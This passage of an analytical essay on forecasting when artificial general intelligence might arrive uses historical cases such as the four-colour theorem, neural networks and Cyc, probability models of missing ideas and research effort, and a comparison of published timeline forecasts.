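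Computers could check arrangements, but the work grew quickly with ring size, the number of countries surrounding an arrangement. A ring of 6 has 31 essentially different colourings, a ring of 14 has 199,291, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million. In the 1960s Heesch and his colleague Karl Dürre estimated that checking ten thousand cases might take 50,000 hours. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer centre in New York, seemed to have found a way to derive the theorem from a single arrangement, but a 26-hour computer run showed that the arrangement lacked the property he needed.

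When Haken and Kenneth Appel started work together in 1972, they doubted that existing computers could finish the proof. By their own account, they therefore first set out to estimate the size of the job. Heesch had noticed three features that no reducible arrangement had ever contained. Checking for these was easy, whereas checking reducibility could take hours, so Appel and Haken looked for unavoidable sets free of two of the features and left the reducibility checks for later. They corrected their program's rules and reran it about every two weeks. By late 1974 they had proved that such a set exists.

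They then tried a restricted version of the problem, in which no two countries with five neighbours touch. It needed only 47 arrangements. They guessed that the full problem would be 50 times as unwieldy, which they considered manageable, so they carried on. Early in 1975 they excluded the third feature too, and were surprised to find that the set only doubled in size. By that summer they believed they had "a good chance" of success. They gave no probability, but few researchers have given such a well-founded estimate of their progress before reaching the goal. They finished in June 1976, after 1,200 hours of computer time.

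They later called the factor of 50 a bit optimistic. The final set was smaller than 47 × 50, or 2,350, so they presumably meant the total labour. Others working on the problem also knew that a proof was close. Frank Allaire in Canada expected to finish within a few months, and people expected Walter Stromquist at Harvard to finish within a year. But William Tutte, a leading expert on such problems, had written in 1974 that the method was extremely unlikely to work, though he welcomed the proof when it came.

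Haken had good reason to distrust a count of finished cases. He had earlier reduced the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about higher-dimensional spheres, to 200 cases and proved 198 of them. He never proved the last two, and Grigori Perelman eventually proved the conjecture by a completely different method. A count of finished cases was much more informative for the four-colour proof, because no single case was essential. If Appel and Haken could not reduce an arrangement, they could change the rules and replace it with others, which they did about 500 times.

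The number of arrangements needed also depended on the proof. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof in the 1990s that needed only 633. John Steinberger used only the most mechanical kind of reducibility in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) and needed 2,822. He notes that all existing proofs follow Heesch's outline. Someone with 600 suitable arrangements in 1970 might have had 95% of those needed for the first proof but only 21% of those needed for the second.

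### Neural networks

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, a network that learned to classify simple patterns by adjusting its weights after each mistake. Only one layer could learn, and nobody had a good method for training several. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot learn some simple distinctions, and interest faded.

The missing method was backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986, so the idea the field lacked was already in print for the last 12 of those 28 years.

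In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved universal approximation theorems for neural networks, but these do not show how to find a network's weights. The same year, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs produced a result more useful to engineers when they trained a network with several layers to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used a network of the same general type to classify photographs in the ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

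| | LeCun's network, 1989 | Krizhevsky's network, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | about 165 times |
| Adjustable weights | about 10,000 | 60 million | about 6,000 times |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 2 times |

The training times are similar because Krizhevsky used two graphics cards, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 1989 no computer could have trained his network in a reasonable time, and nobody had the pictures to train it on. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet only in 2009, after paying thousands of people online to label its photographs.

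Krizhevsky's network also benefited from better techniques. Its units used a simpler function, which had made a smaller test network learn six times faster, and a method called dropout discouraged it from memorising the training images. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, separated some of these causes by rebuilding LeCun's network. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, while the original training took three days. Using the original images and techniques discovered since 1989, he cut its errors by about 60%.

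Missing ideas seem to have caused most of the delay before 1986, and a lack of computing power and data most of it afterwards. The effects of ideas and computing power cannot be separated exactly, because dropout is most useful in a large network and a large network needs a fast computer. But in 2010 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues set a record for reading handwritten digits with little more than a large network, ordinary backpropagation, distorted copies of the training images and a graphics card. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also expected better results simply from faster chips and bigger datasets.

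Researchers in the 1990s could measure error rates on handwritten digits, and these fell steadily. But rival methods did about as well as neural networks on small image datasets, so the scores gave little reason to prefer them. The advantage of neural networks became clear only with far more data, and researchers could not measure it before that data existed.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984. He thought AI programs failed because they lacked common sense, and that people could supply it by writing down in formal logic what everyone knows. Typical entries state that a person cannot be in two places at once or that people stay dead after they die. A separate program, the inference engine, would combine such statements to draw conclusions. Lenat expected that after about a decade of this work, Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

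In 1986 Lenat also estimated that the work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had taken more than 1,000 person-years and contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements. That is nearly a hundred times his estimate, though not every statement is a rule in the sense he meant in 1986. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for some specialised tasks, but it never became generally intelligent or learned mainly by reading. Lenat was still working on it when he died in 2023.

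Heesch and Lenat both guessed the size of the whole job early on. Heesch's guess was about seven times too high, and Lenat's was at least a hundred times too low, if any number of rules would have been enough. But the four-colour problem had a definite standard of completeness. The proof is finished if a list is unavoidable and every item on it is reducible, and anyone can check both conditions. Common sense has no such standard. When Cyc failed to answer an everyday question, its staff could add the missing facts, but they could not tell from the failure even roughly how many similar gaps remained.

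The number of rules in Cyc also could not be used to rule out Hubert Dreyfus's view that no number of written rules would produce common sense. Lenat could always reply that Cyc needed more knowledge, and no one could use the count to refute him.

### What shortened the wait

In all four successful cases, people made rapid progress once they had a quick test that was closely connected to the goal.

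| Case | Class stated | Good test available | Goal reached | Total wait | Wait after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799 | 1901, wind tunnel | 1903 | 104 years | 2 years |
| Chain reaction | 1933 | 1939, neutron counts | 1942 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Four-colour theorem | 1948 | 1972, trial runs | 1976 | 28 years | 4 years |
| Neural networks | 1958 | 2009, ImageNet | 2012 | 54 years | 3 years |
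| Cyc | 1984 | None | Not reached | – | – |

The last column varies much less than the total, partly because of hindsight. The Wrights' 1901 wind tunnel is now easy to identify as the test that mattered, because they flew two years later. At the time, it was one of many devices that inventors had built to measure wings, and Francis Wenham had used the first wind tunnel thirty years earlier. Other starting dates are also defensible. If Kempe's paper counts as the first statement of the four-colour plan, the total wait was 97 years.

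The tests also worked for different reasons. Nuclear physicists could use theory to calculate exactly what value of *k* they needed and how a change of materials would affect it. The Wrights understood much less about why air flows as it does, but they could test a wing in minutes and crash a glider without losing much money. Appel and Haken had an exact definition of success, a rough substitute for it that a computer could check quickly, and an easier version of the problem to practise on. Krizhevsky had no theory that predicted his result, but he had a large public dataset, a score that everyone accepted, and hardware that let him try another design every week.

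A problem can remain unsolved for decades after the physical theory and a numerical target are known. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion of light atoms powers the stars. In 1957 John Lawson published the conditions of temperature, density and time that a fusion reactor would have to meet. Experimenters have come much closer to those conditions, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. One reason is that trials are slow, and testing a new design at full scale can mean building a machine that costs billions of dollars.

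AI researchers have cheap small-scale trials and many numerical targets, but they cannot connect any of these targets to general intelligence as physicists connected *k* to a working reactor. In this they are closer to Krizhevsky than to Fermi, though Krizhevsky had a clearer goal, which was to recognise the pictures.

### The forecasts of insiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the stories of Wilbur Wright and Fermi in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people react without worrying about looking foolish. In the experiment behind his title, smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups mostly looked at one another and stayed put. Yudkowsky expects no signal that would make it equally respectable to say AGI is close.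 He writes that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who will make them.

Szilard lost interest in his patent the same week as the discovery that made it valuable. Tutte dismissed the plan for proving the four-colour theorem two years before it succeeded, and Appel and Haken themselves had doubts four years before they finished the proof.

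A reader on MetaFilter, in a thread also called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), replied that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. The same histories also support this reply. Kempe thought he had a complete proof 97 years before there was one, and Lenat expected to finish in a fraction of the time he spent. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Insiders have greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated how close a solution was, and writers cite the errors that suit their point.

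Yudkowsky's examples do not show that AGI is close, although some readers draw that conclusion. Suppose that in each of the hundred years before 1903, a knowledgeable person said that flight was fifty years away. The statement would have been badly wrong in each of the last five years, as Yudkowsky describes, but someone who heard it in a randomly chosen year would have had only a 5% chance of being within five years of the event. When an invention seems distant, that is weak evidence that it is distant and no evidence that it is close. Yudkowsky accepts this, and claims only that it is hard to guess how many more insights AGI requires.

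Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, has argued that certain achievements will act like canaries in a coal mine and give ample warning of AGI. A critic in the discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* pointed out that this depends on how much time passes between those achievements and AGI. The histories suggest that warning signs existed but that few people could see them. The 1902 glider was a clear sign that powered flight was near, and the neutron counts of 1939 were a clear sign that a reactor was possible. Physicists soon stopped publishing such results because of the war. The Wrights kept their work so quiet that, as American Heritage notes, the press and public still did not know of it when the brothers stopped flying in October 1905. Most people first learned of powered flight from the public flights of 1908, five years after the Wrights had achieved it.

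### The selection problem

Four of these five classes succeeded, but this doesn't mean that a class has an 80% chance of success, because successes are more likely to be remembered. People tell the story of Cayley because aeroplanes turned out to work on principles he had identified. If they had needed a principle he never thought of, few books on innovation would mention his silver disc.

Suppose researchers adopt 100 promising classes of solution, and 30 of them eventually produce a solution. If historians remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will have 27 successes and 7 failures to write about, and the success rate will appear to be 79% instead of 30%.

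Failures are hard to remember partly because they are often small and private. Beryllium and Shimamoto's arrangement are remembered only as episodes in accounts of problems that were eventually solved. Cyc is an exception because it was large, lasted for decades and had a founder who liked to talk about it. Many other groups wrote common-sense rules by hand in the 1980s, and few people now know what became of their programs.

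The waiting times in the cases people remember are probably too short as well. A class of solution that needs 30 years has had time to be recorded as a success, while one that needs 200 may still look like a failure or an open question. Fusion is in this position today, and neural networks were in it for decades. A survey of case histories in 1975 would have listed the perceptron among the abandoned classes. Cyc's approach could in principle also recover, so the list of failures depends on the date of the survey too.

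A fairer sample would have to start from proposals that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Old grant applications might work, because applicants have to describe their approach in advance and funding agencies keep the files of failed projects.

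## From missing ideas to a probability for each year

Someone who believes that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet still has to estimate how likely it is to arrive by 2030 or 2040. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says that if he had to turn such a belief into a forecast, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long several random events take to happen one after another. He would then rescale the result according to how many people do original AI research. He did not do this calculation, but a simple version can be done with a calculator.

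### Waiting for several ideas

Suppose that AGI needs *k* more ideas, that researchers find them one at a time, and that each takes five years on average. Suppose also that the chance of finding the next idea within a year is always the same, about 18%, however long people have already looked for it. The probability that researchers have all *k* ideas within *t* years is then

1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!), where *x* = *t*/5.

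For two ideas and ten years, *x* is 2 and the formula gives 1 − 0.135 × 3, or 59%. A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can apply the formula to several values of *k* and average the results, weighting each by how likely that value seems. The last row of the table gives four values of *k* equal weight.

| Ideas missing | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Median wait |
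|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% | over 99% | 3 years |
| 2 | 59% | 91% | 98% | 8 years |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 71% | 23 years |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 48 years |
| Any of these, equally likely | 38% | 57% | 69% | 16 years |

The probability depends heavily on whether the ideas have to be found in order. Benson-Tilsen expects that many of them do, because people often can't have one insight until they have understood another. If separate groups could look for all the ideas at once, each at the same speed as before, the chance of finding five within ten years would rise from 5% to 48%, and the average over the four cases would rise from 38% to 58%.

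The probability also depends on the number of researchers. If that number doubled steadily over the ten years and discoveries kept pace, the decade would contain as much research as 14 years at the original size, and the probability would rise from 38% to 47%. If half the researchers left at the start, the probability would fall to 22.5%. Benson-Tilsen says he has no idea how many people will be doing original research on AGI in 15 years, and he considers this largely a social question. This uncertainty is one reason he dislikes giving probabilities, which combine things he has thought about carefully with things he can't predict at all.

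### What a discovery does to the forecast

Within this model, finding the solution class can affect the forecast in several ways.

| What the discovery shows | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the number of ideas or the pace | 38% |
| Ten ideas is too many | 50% |
| Five is too many as well | 73% |
| The number is unchanged, but researchers find ideas twice as fast | 57% |

Learning that AGI will be a computer program belongs in the first row for anyone who already understands computers. Demski's claim that deep learning is an adequate paradigm is closer to the third row, although adequacy alone doesn't limit the number of missing ideas. The last row uses a factor of two, about the largest speedup of relevant research that Benson-Tilsen thought likely to come from AI assistance. In this model, people who start from the same forecast and agree about the discovery can end up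 35 percentage points apart, and the model can't show which row is right.

Finding a missing idea can lower the forecast. Suppose researchers find one of the ideas tomorrow and AGI does not follow. They have one fewer to find, but they have also learned that more than one was missing. One, four or nine ideas now remain, and if these are equally likely, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 38% to 34%. A forecaster who already knew that five ideas were missing would raise the forecast from 5% to 14%.

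Ten years without AGI would also change the weights, because a long wait is more likely when many ideas are missing. The chance of waiting more than ten years is 14% if one idea was missing, 41% for two, 95% for five and almost 100% for ten. By Bayes' rule, the four equal weights become about 5%, 16%, 38% and 40%.

The chance of AGI in the second decade is then 30%, compared with 38% in the first. It is 29% in the third, but rises to 33% in the fourth and 40% in the fifth, because by then researchers have had time to find most of the ten ideas. A long failure therefore makes AGI look less likely for a while and more likely again later. This assumes that ten ideas are always enough. If a forecaster also allowed for fifty ideas, or for AGI being impossible, the chance would rise less in the later decades or not at all.

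### Forecasting from effort alone

Some forecasters ask only how much effort people have already put in and how much a problem of this kind might need, without guessing the number of missing ideas.

Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a method for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten, such as fusion power or machine superintelligence. He wrote it up as an essay to accompany an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014). He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until people have spent a certain amount of resources on it, and that nobody knows the amount. If it could be anywhere from *x* to *y*, and each factor of ten in between is equally likely, the chance of success by the time they have spent *z* is

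log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Under a log-uniform distribution, every doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the probability of success. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between 10,000 and 100 million years of researchers' work. That range covers four factors of ten, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. If researchers have already put in a million years without success, only two factors of ten remain, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. If the upper limit were 10 billion years instead, the next doubling would have only a 7.5% chance. The forecaster has to guess the upper limit, and past effort provides little evidence about it.

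Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then α/*z*, where *z* is the effort so far and α describes how quickly the problem tends to be solved. He thinks people will find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why we should expect problem difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution.

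He gives two cases where the log-uniform method fails. A project may include a large, predictable job as well as the unknown part, so it can't succeed until people finish that job. Or people may already know a slow method that is certain to work, which limits how difficult the problem can be. For AGI, simulated evolution might set such a limit.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied similar reasoning to AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built in later years.

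One candidate is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the first *n* attempts all fail, the next has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting each month as an attempt raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the problem has changed.

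Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* controls how much each failure counts. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson prefers an *N* of about 300. He based this on a few comparisons, including a list of 11 ambitious scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years to complete. He calls the comparisons weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

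With *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, the yearly chance of AGI was 1/300 in 1956 and 1/364 after 64 years of failure. Because this drop is less than a fifth, Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI soon. Anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 because of past failures must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

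This version gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The figure rises to 8% if an attempt means a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15% if it means a fixed percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast in 2021, so the following years contained more attempts. Davidson combined the three versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

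Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the model useless, arguing that no clear event counts as the "first trial", so its chance of success is meaningless. Davidson accepts that real research is not a series of identical attempts, but argues that this simplification hardly affects his results, which depend on the starting values. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years of the field, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two. This happened because they included no information about how many steps were left, so it remained possible that there was only one.

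The model deliberately leaves out any judgement about how far researchers have come towards AGI. Davidson thinks this makes its near-term probabilities too high for 2021, when the best systems were clearly far from AGI. The model works better as a starting point that a forecaster updates with evidence from current systems. A forecaster who starts with an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 should raise it to about 15% after seeing results that are twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. If the results are ten times as likely, the probability should rise to 47%. Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree mainly about how large this ratio is.

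### Inputs that grow quickly

Carl Shulman argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because the field is rapidly increasing its resources. In an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes, Shulman says that the computing power used for machine learning was growing four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI. Researchers were therefore moving much faster than before through the range of amounts that AGI might need.

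We can calculate this exactly with the log-uniform formula. Suppose AGI needs up to a million times as much computing power as the largest training run so far, with each factor of ten equally likely. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski quotes Vladimir Nesov's estimate that the computing power of leading training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 each year. At that pace, AGI has a 9% chance of arriving in the first year and a 46% chance within five. If computing power only doubled every two years, the chances would be 2.5% and 13%.

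Demski himself gave no more than a 10% chance that larger training runs alone would produce superintelligence by 2030. To get a figure that low from the formula, he would have to spread his uncertainty over at least 27 factors of ten. A simpler explanation is that he doubts computing power is the only thing missing.

Benson-Tilsen makes this objection. He says the part of Shulman's argument he quotes is valid if every input AGI needs is growing. But he thinks AGI also needs exceptional thinkers working on the nature of intelligence, and their number has grown much less than computing power. He says many new AI researchers think alike, and many work on enlarging or applying existing ideas. He also thinks extra people can hardly speed up discoveries that have to come in order.

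His objection weakens the argument but does not remove it. Suppose AGI needs both the computing power and the missing ideas, and the two arrive independently. The Erlang mixture gives a 22.5% chance that researchers find the ideas within five years. Multiplying this by the 46% chance for computing power gives about a 10% chance of having both. With the slower growth in computing power, the chance would be 3%. Fast growth in one input can therefore more than triple the forecast even when another input does not grow.

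However, the two inputs are probably not independent. Researchers use computers to test ideas, so cheaper computing may also help them find the ideas. A reader of the dialogue expected AGI in the 2030s even if language models stopped improving, because by then many groups could afford experiments with networks the size of a human brain.

### Counting insights

If AGI depends on ideas, a forecaster might list the ideas people have already had and extrapolate from them. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published an interactive forecasting model based on how insights accumulate. In the model, an insight is a fundamental advance that lets AI systems do more without using more resources, such as computing power.

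Such a model needs an estimate of the fraction of necessary insights that people already have, and this can't be worked out from a list of past insights. Suppose a historian lists 60 insights from the 70 years since 1956. If these are 90% of the total, about seven remain, and researchers will need eight more years at the same pace. If they are 60%, 40 remain and will take 47 years. If they are 30%, the rest will take 163 years.

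If the pace is constant and *f* is the fraction already found, the remaining time is 70 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years, whether the historian lists 60 insights or 600. A more detailed list can show whether the pace is changing, but the result depends on which insights the historian considers important. Recent ideas are especially hard to judge. For example, few people in 1974 would have listed backpropagation.

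### Will the yearly chance fall after 2030?

Forecasters who agree on the chance of AGI by 2030 can still disagree about the years that follow. The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In the dialogue, Demski said that his hazard rate would drop sharply after about 2030. Benson-Tilsen could not see why it should drop rather than stay about the same, as if people drew from an urn every year with a 10% chance of success. A constant 10% rate would give a 41% chance of AGI within five years and 65% within ten.

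Demski's main reason was that he thought companies could not keep paying for training runs roughly ten times as large as the previous ones past 2030, and perhaps not past 2028, unless something extreme happened. If investors lost confidence earlier, the companies would have to rely on revenue from their products. His other reason was that he would doubt deep learning if it had produced nothing extraordinary by then.

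Benson-Tilsen asked, "Why no smear?" He said the present methods might need a tiny bit more work, somewhat more, or a great deal more. He didn't understand why someone would expect success after one or two further increases in scale, but think AGI could be decades away if those failed. Demski answered that what he learned about the methods would change his view gradually, and that the sudden drop came from the money running out.

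A made-up example separates the two effects. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are nearly sufficient. If they are, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year while computing power grows at its present pace, and a 5% chance each year once that growth slows. If they are not, the chance is 2% every year. The table gives the forecaster's hazard rate under different assumptions about when growth slows.

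| Year | Growth never slows | It slows after year 5 | It slows after year 3, 5 or 7, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

If growth never slows, each year of failure lowers the rate a little as the forecaster loses confidence in present methods. The steep fall in the next column comes almost entirely from assuming that growth slows at a known date. If the forecaster is unsure of the date, most of that fall becomes gradual. Benson-Tilsen is therefore right that uncertainty should smooth the drop, but Demski can still expect the rate to be much lower in the mid-2030s than it is now.

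How much the growth of computing power matters is still disputed. The example assumes that, if present methods are nearly sufficient, slower growth cuts the yearly chance of AGI from 20% to 5%. This makes sense if AGI requires a larger training run. If it instead requires an idea that researchers will find through experiments, the amount of computing power they have may matter more than how fast it is growing. The data centres will still be there in 2031, so the chance of finding the idea could remain high.

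Benson-Tilsen's figures imply a rising hazard rate. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that. The midpoints of these ranges give a rate of about 0.5% a year at first and 1.3% a year later. The Erlang model predicts a rate that starts low and rises if several ideas are missing, because researchers can't find the last one until they have found the others.

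### Published forecasts

Benson-Tilsen put his median at about 2075 and stressed that all his numbers were rough guesses. He gave each year in the later period more probability because he thought the missing ideas might take only a couple of decades to find. He would have chosen a later median if he had expected funding for AI to collapse, but language models already seemed likely to make a lot of money. He included a long tail to cover the chance that AGI is extremely hard, that civilisation collapses first or that people agree not to build it.

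In 2025 he put the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 0.5% to 1%. He said he would disagree with someone who gave 10%, but that they would have little to argue about from the number alone. If someone gave around 25%, he would expect a specific belief to explain the difference.

Demski gave probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30% for superintelligence by about 2030 at different points in the discussion, ending at 30%. Near the end he also gave a 30% probability to a slightly different claim, that people could build strongly superhuman AI within a few years once AI tools made it easy to find, combine and program all existing ideas.

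Demski's move from 60% to 30% for superintelligence by 2030 corresponds to a large change of mind about what is missing. He thought companies had been making one major change of method every two years. If such changes arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least two within five years is 71%, and the chance of at least five is 11%. Suppose superintelligence will not arrive by 2030 unless two changes are enough to produce it. Demski would then have to be 84% sure that two are enough to reach 60%, but only 42% sure to reach 30%. This ignores the time between the last change of method and superintelligence itself, so he would have to be more confident than this in both cases.

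The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does not count missing ideas. One version of its timelines model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can do the work of expert programmers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. A separate model estimates how much AI systems that can program at expert level would speed up the rest of AI research. The forecasters then adjust the results using their judgement. Demski summarised *AI 2027* as claiming that an intelligence explosion will probably begin between 2027 and 2030. The group's approach can allow for missing ideas, but only if AI systems that are good at programming are also good enough at finding those ideas.

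The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median is later. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

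Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, has questions about when two kinds of general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed a median date of August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a set of tests that includes an exam for American school-leavers and an old video game. The second question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

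These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | 8% by 2036 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AI changes the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out | Median about 2075 |
| Demski, 2025 | AI does almost anything better than people | 30% by about 2030 |
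| Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including a robotics task | Median October 2032 |

A system could meet Alexander's condition but fail the institute's, because 10% of jobs can include many occupations where people remain better. Benson-Tilsen's definition also differs from both, so part of the forty-year gap between his median and Alexander's may come from their definitions rather than from how fast they expect AI to progress.

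The Erlang model can be used to convert each median into a number of missing ideas, because the median wait for *k* ideas is about (*k* − 1/3) times the average wait for one. None of these forecasters arrived at their dates this way, so the table shows only how many ideas would fit each date at a given pace.

| Median date | 2 years per idea | 5 years per idea | 10 years per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
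| Metaculus, October 2032 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Alexander, 2034 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Benson-Tilsen, about 2075 | 26 | 11 | 5 or 6 |

Someone who expects a new idea every two years and thinks twelve are missing will forecast a similar median date for AGI to someone who expects one every ten years and thinks three are missing. The main difference is that the second forecast is wider, because delays tend to average out over twelve quick steps but a single late discovery among three slow ones can add decades.

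Alexander's forecast is more spread out than the model would give for any fixed number of missing ideas. If two ideas were missing and took an average of five years each, a quarter of the probability would fall in the first five years and another quarter after about 13 years. Alexander puts a quarter by 2027 and another quarter after 2045, which is 19 years away. To get that spread from the model, a forecaster has to give substantial weight both to the possibility that no ideas are missing and to the possibility that many are.
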